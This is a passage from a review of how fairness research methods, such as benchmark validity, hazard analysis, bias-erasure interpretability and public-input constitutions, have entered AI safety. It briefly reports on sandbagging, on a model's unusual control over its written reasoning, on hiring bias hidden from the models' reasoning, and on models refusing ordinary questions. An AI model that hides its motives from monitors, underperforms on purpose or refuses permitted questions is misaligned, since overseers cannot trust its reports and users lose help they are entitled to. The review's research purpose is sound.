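Suppose the sample has three answers. The last column shows how a careful reader from the group concerned might count them.

| Answer | Benchmark | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Compares older workers to worn-out machines | 1 | 1 |
| Calls a disabled woman "inspirational" for doing her shopping | 0 | 1 |
| Quotes a comparison of women to animals in order to condemn it | 1 | 0 |
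| **Total** | **2** | **2** |

The totals agree, but the benchmark is wrong about two of the three answers. A filter built with it would block the criticism of sexism and let the patronising remark through. Wallach and colleagues warn that a system could similarly censor people from these groups who want help writing about their own lives.

The two mistakes need different fixes. The definition left out "inspirational", which a disabled person could point out without knowing any machine learning. The counting procedure ignored the purpose of the quotation, so the people marking the text need better instructions. When researchers don't separate the definition from the counting procedure, outsiders can object only to the finished instrument, which few of them can understand. Wallach and colleagues found this fault in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Neither had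 a precise definition of a stereotype, so paid online workers had to decide whether, for instance, a true generalisation counted.

Researchers can also check a test against other tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things do not. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends a model from social science in which several tests share a hidden quality. In its simplest form,

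score = loading × hidden quality + error

where the loading shows how strongly the test reflects that quality. If the scores are standardised and the errors are independent, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Now suppose that a test of harmlessness has a correlation of 0.3 with other tests of harmlessness and 0.8 with tests of mathematics. It probably measures how capable a model is, and a developer could raise the score without making the model any safer.

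How common such problems are is the subject of a large review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly up to 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. About 8% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment. The experts found that:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness"
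- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks
- 12% took their questions only from material that was easy to obtain
- 53% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models

Benchmarks built from convenient material can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Some reuse questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that two people read. The review covers academic benchmarks, but companies run many of their safety tests privately.

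Anthropic's 2026 system card reports uncertainty better than most of these papers, giving margins of error for many results. But those margins cover only chance variation. Scoring a thousand more answers would make the score for demeaning text more precise without broadening the narrow definition it relies on.

The card tests for stereotypes with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of its questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown", while others supply the missing facts. A model that always answered "unknown" would get full marks on the first kind and fail every one of the second, so reporting both scores exposes it. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on the first kind and 89.9% on the second. Three other Claude models scored between 98.6% and 100% on the first kind, so those questions can no longer separate the models. Choosing the right person in a short story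 also doesn't show how a model would rank job applicants, which is closer to what Tamkin and colleagues tested in 2023.

Fairness researchers did much to bring construct validity, an existing concept, into AI, and it has since reached safety institutions. The UK AI Security Institute is among the review team's affiliations. Technical researchers are taking up the criticism too. Several interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that their peers reduce complicated harms to a single number.

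Psychologists usually assume that people taking a test are trying to answer it, but an advanced model might do badly on purpose, which safety researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this in its monitoring, but it also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company treats that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Hidden abilities are a central difficulty in the new-problem account, and a clearer definition would not remove it.

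### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

A valid test of a model's answers may still reveal little about harm. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues, the group behind DeepMind's list of risks, proposed testing generative AI at three layers. Take false medical advice:

- **Capability.** How often does the model give false advice when somebody asks for help?
- **Human interaction.** Do people believe the advice and act on it?
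- **Systemic impact.** What happens to public health, or to trust in doctors, once millions of people use the model?

Results at one layer can reverse those at another. Suppose model A gives false advice in 2% of its answers and sounds so confident that half of the people who receive it believe it. Model B gives false advice in 4% of its answers but urges people to check, and only a tenth believe it. Among 1,000 answers,

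A: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 people misled

B: 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 4 people misled

A would do better on a capability test, although B misleads fewer people. Evaluating the systemic layer could change the verdict again, because if every clinic in a country relied on B, the same error could reach all of them at once, and patients would have no independent second opinion.

Nearly all current testing is at the capability layer. Silva and Oduro likewise found that safety papers rarely study people or systems in actual use. Only 13% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used human ratings, and raters are not necessarily people affected by the answers. NIST's ARIA pilot tested at the second layer, but it was too small and short to measure effects on society.

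The 2026 system card has the same gap. Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm measured whether the model's replies were appropriate, not how people who received such replies fared. The company also tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to influence opinion. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with greater concern about manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test was too easy to separate strong models from one another. An experiment with people could have provided better evidence, but deceiving them about real political questions would raise ethical problems.

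Researchers on explainable AI built tools to show why a model had reached an answer, assuming that this would help people decide when to trust it. Bo and colleagues recount that later experiments found explanations could lead people to rely too much on the model and make worse decisions. They see a risk that safety researchers will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

The three-layer framework combines two research traditions. Fairness researchers had long argued that the same score causes different harm depending on who uses it, and safety engineers had long studied accidents in which every component worked as designed. Neither group can easily measure systemic impact, because once everyone uses a technology, there are no non-users for comparison.

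### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers can look for such harms before they happen by using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts ask who or what is supposed to keep the system safe, what information those controllers receive and how their actions could make matters worse, rather than which part might break.

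Shalaleh Rismani, later a core writer of the International AI Safety Report, recommended System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the 2023 Stanford workshop on sociotechnical safety. STPA starts from harms and losses, which Rismani said helps establish who is accountable, and it can allow for systems whose abilities keep changing, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. That year Rismani and colleagues also applied it to text-to-image models, looking for hazards in how teams prepared data, combined models and put them to use.

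The self-harm results for Fable 5.1 can illustrate the steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is serious harm to a user. The hazard is a chatbot that makes self-harm sound helpful or feeds a user's fear of asking for help.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Anthropic trains the model and writes the standing instructions for its own app. Other companies write the instructions for theirs. Tests, expert reviews and complaints carry information back.
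3. **Find unsafe control actions.** A company might launch an app without safety instructions, add them too late, or remove them because users find the replies too cautious.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The company may not know how much the model depends on the instructions. Or users may complain to the company, which never tells Anthropic.

A benchmark would record the difference between 60% and 94%, which would suggest a need for more training. The analysis also raises the question of whether a company should be able to switch the instructions off without noticing. Raji and Dobbe's account of the Uber crash is similar, since the managers had the information they needed but rarely used it.

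Hazard analysis, by contrast, comes entirely from safety engineering, which had used it for aircraft and industrial plants. Researchers on the social effects of AI borrowed it and widened the list of losses to include discrimination and loss of dignity, and the control structure to include the people affected. AI safety researchers could also apply it to loss of control by asking who can stop a model and how those people would learn that they should.

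STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and its results depend on what the analysts know and are willing to write down. The analysts also need the power to act on what they find. Anthropic changed the instructions in its own app before launch to discourage replies that describe self-harm as effective, but it can only "encourage" other companies to add similar safeguards unless it makes them a condition of using the model.

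## Bias research tools reused to study model internals

Audits and benchmarks measure a model's answers, while interpretability researchers study the calculations that produce them. This matters for safety because a model might behave well in a test for the wrong reasons. Gender bias suits interpretability experiments because it is easy to provoke by changing a single word, and the researcher knows in advance which answers should stay the same.

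### Tracing bias through a model

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the ways a cause produces an effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated the parts of a language model as mediators.

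They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of two possible next words:

y = P(he) / P(she)

For the nurse, y was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", it rose to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. The total effect of the change is

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Each component of the model produces numbers, called activations, for each sentence. To measure how much of the effect passes through one component, the researchers mixed the two sentences:

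direct effect = y(man sentence, component's nurse activation) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse sentence, component's man activation) / y(nurse) − 1

If inserting one component's "man" activation into the nurse sentence doubled the ratio y from 0.14 to 0.28, that component's indirect effect would be 1, which is very little of the total effect.

Vig and colleagues averaged such effects over 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in a small version of GPT-2 but only 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the bias came from training. They used a second set of sentences to examine attention heads, which control how much a model draws on each earlier word. Replacing the activations of 10 heads had as much effect as replacing all 144.

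Researchers now call this replacement activation patching, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis. It works for any behaviour that a researcher can switch on and off by changing the input. For instance, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses it to study how models interpret code that contains conflicting clues. The method also has origins outside the gender study. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists that study beside other work from 2020 on "interchange interventions", which are essentially the same operation.

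Patching can also mislead, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Suppose a model writes "he" if either of two components signals a man. Inserting one signal into the nurse sentence changes the answer, so that component looks decisive. Removing the same signal from the man sentence changes nothing, because the other component still works, so now it looks irrelevant. In general,

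effect of removal = effect of insertion + interaction

and here 0 = 1 + (−1). On a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues, rankings of attention heads by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.60. On a task about years, in the largest GPT-2, it fell to 0.10. Removal is the more common method today, and GPT-2 is known to contain backup heads that take over when others stop working. A safety inspector who tested components one at a time by removal could miss them.

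### Removing a concept

A second group of techniques deletes information instead of tracing it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, the paper on word embeddings that Adam Kalai co-wrote, subtracted the word vectors of ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and found the main direction that the differences shared. With that direction scaled to length 1 and called g, they corrected every word w that ought to be neutral:

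w′ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose each word vector has two numbers, the gender direction g is (1, 0), and the vector w for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product w · g is 0.6, so the corrected vector is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which has no component along the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues then scaled each corrected vector back to length 1. They left words such as "queen" unchanged because these refer to gender by definition.

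Gender bias can also remain in the distances between supposedly neutral words after an embedding is corrected. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) could still recover the bias from such distances after correction, and concluded in *Lipstick on a Pig* that corrections of this kind mostly hid it.

The following year both joined Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, in proposing a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection:

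1. Train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict gender.
2. Remove the direction the classifier used.
3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

Removing ten directions learned in this way reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten chosen by hand. After 35 rounds, the classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. But a small neural network, which can use nonlinear patterns, still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy.

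Removing dozens of directions also destroys unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection gave similar protection and disturbed the other words less. *LEACE* (2023) then supplied a proof. By the usual measures of error, a linear predictor of gender does no better than a constant guess exactly when men and women have the same average vector. It is therefore enough to bring the averages together, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change:

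r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, W rescales the data so they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part linked to the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two groups.

Deleting a concept from a model, a technique for making classifiers fairer, also shows whether the model was using that concept. *LEACE* erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of seven language models. The prediction error of one model, LLaMA 7B, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69, so the model had evidently relied on the part-of-speech information.

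### Bias in Bios

At the 2019 FAT* conference, Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors including Hanna Wallach, Alexandra Chouldechova and Adam Kalai presented Bias in Bios, a dataset of short web biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The copy that Ravfogel and colleagues used had 393,423 biographies and 28 professions. A classifier predicts each person's profession, and researchers check whether it recognises, for example, female surgeons as often as male ones.

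*LEACE* measured this difference across all the professions. Erasing gender reduced it from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised the difference to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, even though a linear predictor still could not detect gender in those vectors.

One possible reason is that men and women can have the same average overall but different averages within a profession. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But among nurses, the number is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a classifier can use it to treat male and female nurses differently. Ravfogel and colleagues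 anticipated this problem in 2020 and trained each gender classifier on one profession at a time.

Non-linear traces are even harder to remove. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a way to do so using a neural network, but *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can hide them from every non-linear classifier without damaging the data. A safety team that tried to erase a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon would face the same difficulty, because the knowledge could remain even if a linear classifier failed to find it.

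In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the Bias in Bios dataset to represent a problem in AI safety. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, it may learn to seek approval instead of behaving well, and the training data may contain no examples that distinguish the two. Their training set had the same ambiguity because it contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by learning gender and ignoring profession.

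They first used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations with a small number of active features, many of which a person can interpret. They then used the indirect effect, as Vig and colleagues had, to find 67 features that influenced the classifier. After looking at the text that activated each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched those off. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

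| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the third column, 50% means that gender had no influence. The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses.

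The model had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The people who inspected its features knew what a gender stereotype looks like, but nobody knows what the features of a hidden aim would look like, or whether a person would recognise them. Researchers still use the test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar accuracy on it with fewer features and less computing time.

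### Bias in hiring prompts

Samuel Marks later joined Anthropic and returned to studying discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues had largely removed bias from Claude 2.0 by adding a short instruction to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt resembled a real hiring task.

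Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

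Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers deleted phrases praising diversity from Meta's page, since these might have explained the bias, but the gaps remained. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Safety researchers hope to catch misconduct by reading models' reasoning, and in these cases they would have seen only ordinary comments on qualifications.

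Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of four models with downloadable weights. They found directions for race and gender in Tamkin and colleagues' artificial examples and applied a variant of the 2016 projection:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v is an activation, u is the direction for race or gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates average 3 along the direction and white candidates average 1, the edit sets everybody to 2. The 2016 formula would set everybody to 0, a value typical of neither group. In early trials, setting the value to 0 left Gemma-3, a Google model, unable to give valid answers.

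The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a link to a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse, so the directions represented more than names. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

This edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model through its public interface cannot make it. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025 and have successors, so the gaps may now differ in size. The finding that a reassuring test result may not hold with a more realistic prompt is less likely to be out of date.

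### People or citations

Shared authors show where a person carried a technique from one project to the next.

| From | To | Shared author |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis of gender bias (2020) | Sparse feature circuits (2024) | Yonatan Belinkov |
| Debiased word embeddings (2016) | Iterative nullspace projection (2020) | None |
| Iterative nullspace projection (2020) | LEACE (2023) | Shauli Ravfogel |
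| Bias in Bios (2019) | Sparse feature circuits (2024) | None |
| LEACE (2023) | The type of edit used in the hiring study | Nora Belrose |
| Sparse feature circuits (2024) | The hiring study (2025) | Samuel Marks |

Belinkov is the clearest link. He co-wrote *Shielded Representations* and a 2022 study that used patching to locate facts in GPT models. His job history doesn't show a connection to AI safety, since he worked at the Technion in Israel in both 2020 and 2024, but his funding does. By 2024, he and a colleague had an Open Philanthropy grant for alignment research.

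Most of the people who brought these techniques to safety research were language-processing researchers rather than fairness specialists who changed fields. Belinkov was already studying the insides of language models before 2020. Vig and colleagues called gender bias a "case study", and Ravfogel and colleagues presented their method as a general one that they had tested mainly on bias. The fairness community's clearest contribution was Bias in Bios, which influenced safety research only through citations. Roytburg and Miller's network doesn't show this kind of influence because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence and left them out.

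Citations also miss some of this influence. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the insides of language models. One grew out of natural language processing. The other, which has close ties to AI safety, began with image recognition and moved to language around 2021. They argue that the second community often reinvented the first one's methods, and that popular guides for newcomers start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer using these lists could learn activation patching without coming across the earlier bias research behind it.

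## Participation and evidence from people

Fairness researchers brought several practices to AI safety, most of them from the social sciences and design. They involve the people a system affects, study users directly, state their own standpoint, and submit research on people to ethical review. Some interpretability work, such as editing a model's activations, can be done without human participants.

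Researchers in machine learning for social good had argued for paying participants before ChatGPT was released. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommended it because researchers can otherwise take a community's time and knowledge and give little back. Payment doesn't determine who leads a project, though, and the community organisations interviewed for *Come to us first* (2024) wanted to lead projects themselves. The study found that visiting technology teams often knew little about the place or about participatory methods. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists 26 organisations that encourage developers to give affected communities a voice, and describes a gap between this guidance and current practice.

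Bo and colleagues surveyed safety and ethics researchers about studies of people, and they argue for such studies. In a statement of standpoint, they disclose that all six of them have run them and that three also engage with technical AI safety, so that readers can take this background into account.

Ethical review is routine in universities but less consistent elsewhere. Some of Bo's interviewees in companies and non-profits had no formal review body, which made risky studies hard to run. A manager at one non-profit worked around this by funding student fellowships at universities. Two other interviewees cited Facebook's 2014 experiment on whether moods spread through its network as an example of what can go wrong.

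### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI. In the method's original form, a model compares pairs of answers against a list of written principles, the "constitution", and its choices become the training signal. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let the public write the list. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and the results appeared at FAccT.

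The 1,002 participants were US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the survey company could not track. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started from 21 example statements, cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275. One rejected statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do.

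The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. To find statements that both groups liked, the researchers calculated

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

and kept statements above roughly 0.72. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and gets in. Another with 95% support in A and 70% in B has slightly more support overall (87%), but it scores only 0.665 and fails.

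*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the results but calls the process a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this criticism, but it protects a minority only if the minority's votes set it apart as a group. Disabled people who voted like everyone else on most subjects would not be set apart this way, so their objections to a single statement would hardly affect its score.

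The public's final list had 75 principles and Anthropic's own had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the ideas overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

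| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

On the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. On harmlessness, one model led by 22 points, which means that raters preferred it about 53% of the time. The difference was just statistically significant, but it isn't certain which model did better, because Huang and colleagues label the measure "harmfulness" in their table and discuss it as harmlessness.

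The public model's answers to political questions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the opinions of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer such questions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

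Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this still needed investigation. The experiment also compared two texts rather than the processes that produced them, so an Anthropic employee could have written the same rule about disability and presumably obtained the same reduction in bias. The better argument for asking the public is that people should have a say in systems that affect them, which benchmark scores cannot prove or refute.

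### Google DeepMind's focus groups

A representative sample contains few members of any small group. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues therefore chose participants for *STELA* (2024) from historically marginalised communities. The researchers included William Isaac and Iason Gabriel, who had both worked on DeepMind's 2021 list of risks. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight 90-minute video discussions with 44 people in the United States, two each with female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. They paid participants $75 an hour, and DeepMind's own ethics committee approved the study.

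The procedure had four stages:

1. Experts on abuse aimed at each group suggested themes. The researchers used a language model to play a hostile user and a chatbot, and picked out ambiguous conversations.
2. Participants rated each conversation and gave reasons, then discussed it with a moderator and rated it again.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules and merged similar ones, leaving 38.
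4. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from applying. Another wanted the chatbot to say that it could not judge and to refer the user to someone who could.

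Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with those that developers had published for Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. The table shows how the rules divide among five of their ten categories.

| Category | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
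| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The developers mostly wanted to prevent offensive or dangerous answers, while the participants also wanted answers that were fair, cited sources and didn't overstate what the chatbot knew. But the participants could react only to conversations the researchers had chosen to illustrate harmful speech, so the absence of rules about human rights or existential risk doesn't show that they were unconcerned about either.

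Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not write the rules or talk to the chatbot themselves. The researchers also did not train a model on the rules, so they could not measure an effect on its behaviour to compare with Anthropic's. They left open whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules, and what to do when a community's preferences conflict with human rights law.

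### Whether the experiments lasted

Anthropic's experiment had one documented effect on a product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added a principle from the public process, telling Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and that this reduced stereotyping. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic's announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. According to its transparency page, Anthropic still trains models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 (released in September 2026), towards the values in its constitution.

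Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that Anthropic proved public participation was feasible and then ignored the evidence. This overlooks the disability principle in Claude 3, but it fairly describes how the company wrote the 2026 document. The new format also makes the old method hard to reuse, because Polis produces short, separate statements, while Anthropic now wants to explain its reasons and how to weigh one value against another. Huang and colleagues had left such trade-offs to the model.

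In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans. Of those surveyed, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The company called the survey its first conversation with the general public, although in 2023 it had asked a thousand Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The announcement does not describe any way for the answers to change how a model is trained.

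Researchers still draw on the focus-group method, at least as a model. *CALMA* (2025) builds on both experiments and proposes another way for particular communities to choose the values that matter for a model. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) cites the focus groups and applies a community-centred approach to testing healthcare chatbots.

### The Stanford workshop

Researchers from both companies presented these experiments to people from both fields at the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety in November 2023. Deep Ganguli described Anthropic's public constitution, and Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel described the focus groups. In its account, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls the improvement in Anthropic's bias scores "modest".

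Shazeda Ahmed opened the meeting with her research on the safety community and the risk that it excludes outsiders. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then used safety researchers' own mathematics to argue for wider participation. A system that maximises an imperfect measure may sacrifice what the measure leaves out, as in reward hacking. If only a few similar people design the measure, they are likely to leave out more of what other people value.

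Others doubted that the public was taking part at the right stage. Nathan Lambert of the research institute AI2 observed that nobody fully understood what fine-tuning does to a model. If a model has already absorbed a bias from billions of web pages, rules that the public adds at the end may not remove it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut questioned whether humans share a single set of wishes that a model could be aligned with. When Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed aligning AI with the norms of communities, the audience asked who would decide those norms and how minorities would fare.

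The workshop shows that the fields could work on a common problem when they had something specific to discuss. According to the center's account, much work on AI safety omits community advocacy groups, and the workshop did not settle exactly what role they should have. The two fields have not had equal standing at later meetings. One of Bo's interviewees said of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another felt that the conference's attempts to bring the fields together had not quite worked.

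### What researchers want and what they do

In a study published in August 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, including interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Respondents rated how often they used such methods and how much they wanted to, and the second rating was higher in every discipline and for every type of method. Sociotechnical researchers gave the highest ratings on both questions. The only clear preference between types of method was for studying people in real settings rather than laboratories.

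The gap suggests that few respondents reject human research in principle, but it is easy to read too much into it. Respondents could say they wanted to do more human research without giving anything up, and the survey did not ask whether they also wanted to run more benchmarks than they had time for.

The respondents also rated how useful they found methods with and without people for studying four risks. The table shows sums of the effects that Bo and colleagues estimated, with a current, high-risk scenario as the baseline. A positive number is how many points higher, on a five-point scale, the group rated the methods involving people.

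| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Programmers losing their skills | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Human extinction | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of linguistic diversity | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers valued methods involving people less than sociotechnical researchers did, but still preferred them for the problem of biased decisions. The wording of the options probably also affected their answers. For extinction, the options involving people were engaging expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems, neither of which resembles a study of ordinary users.

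Lack of time was the greatest barrier, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of money at 2.3. Disciplines did not differ significantly on these practical barriers, but they did on three others.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Complying with ethics rules | 1.6 | 0.7 |

One interviewee had designed a study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, then lost the grant that would have covered its estimated cost of $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. This interviewee also described a colleague who ran large human studies but wanted to go back to benchmarks, which can give a good result in a few months. Studies of people also have practical problems that benchmarks don't, such as impostors who sign up to get paid.

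Some barriers were social. One student's supervisor cared only about benchmarks, so the student worked questions about people into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman".

The sample limits how far these findings apply. Most respondents came through one conference meant to mix disciplines, 91% worked in North America or Europe, and only seven of the 93 worked in industry, where developers test most frontier models. Interviewees had volunteered for a follow-up conversation and probably already favoured research with human participants. Bo and colleagues therefore think the true divide is wider than they measured. That is plausible, but they would need to sample the sceptics they missed to show it.

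Bo and colleagues also warn that researchers could meet their request through "human-washing", their term for including human subjects superficially to make research look valid. If conferences began to require evidence from people, for instance, a team could ask 20 online workers to rate a chatbot's answers and call the result a study of harm, without measuring any effect on people. Bo and colleagues would rather funders paid the real cost of good studies and students had a second supervisor who knew the methods.

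### Safety researchers' replies

Studies with people are slow and AI models keep changing, so a trial that takes a year to plan, approve and run may produce results about a model that nobody uses any more. A technical researcher from industry told Bo and colleagues that companies update models too often to test every version with people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, made a similar complaint to the publication Transformer about peer review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Hobbhahn compared to three years in other fields.

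This is a good reason not to require a trial before every release, but a weaker reason to do without trials, since people change more slowly than models. If a trial finds that users trust confident answers more than hesitant ones, that finding may well hold for the next model, and a quick test can check how confident that model sounds.

Some researchers would replace participants with simulations, particularly when studying effects on whole populations. A language model can simulate thousands of users overnight at little cost. But the simulation relies on the model's predictions of how people would react, which is what a human study would measure, so researchers would still need some real participants to check those predictions.

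Technical researchers and others also complain about the quality of existing studies. A governance specialist called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a sociotechnical researcher said some did not answer their own research question.

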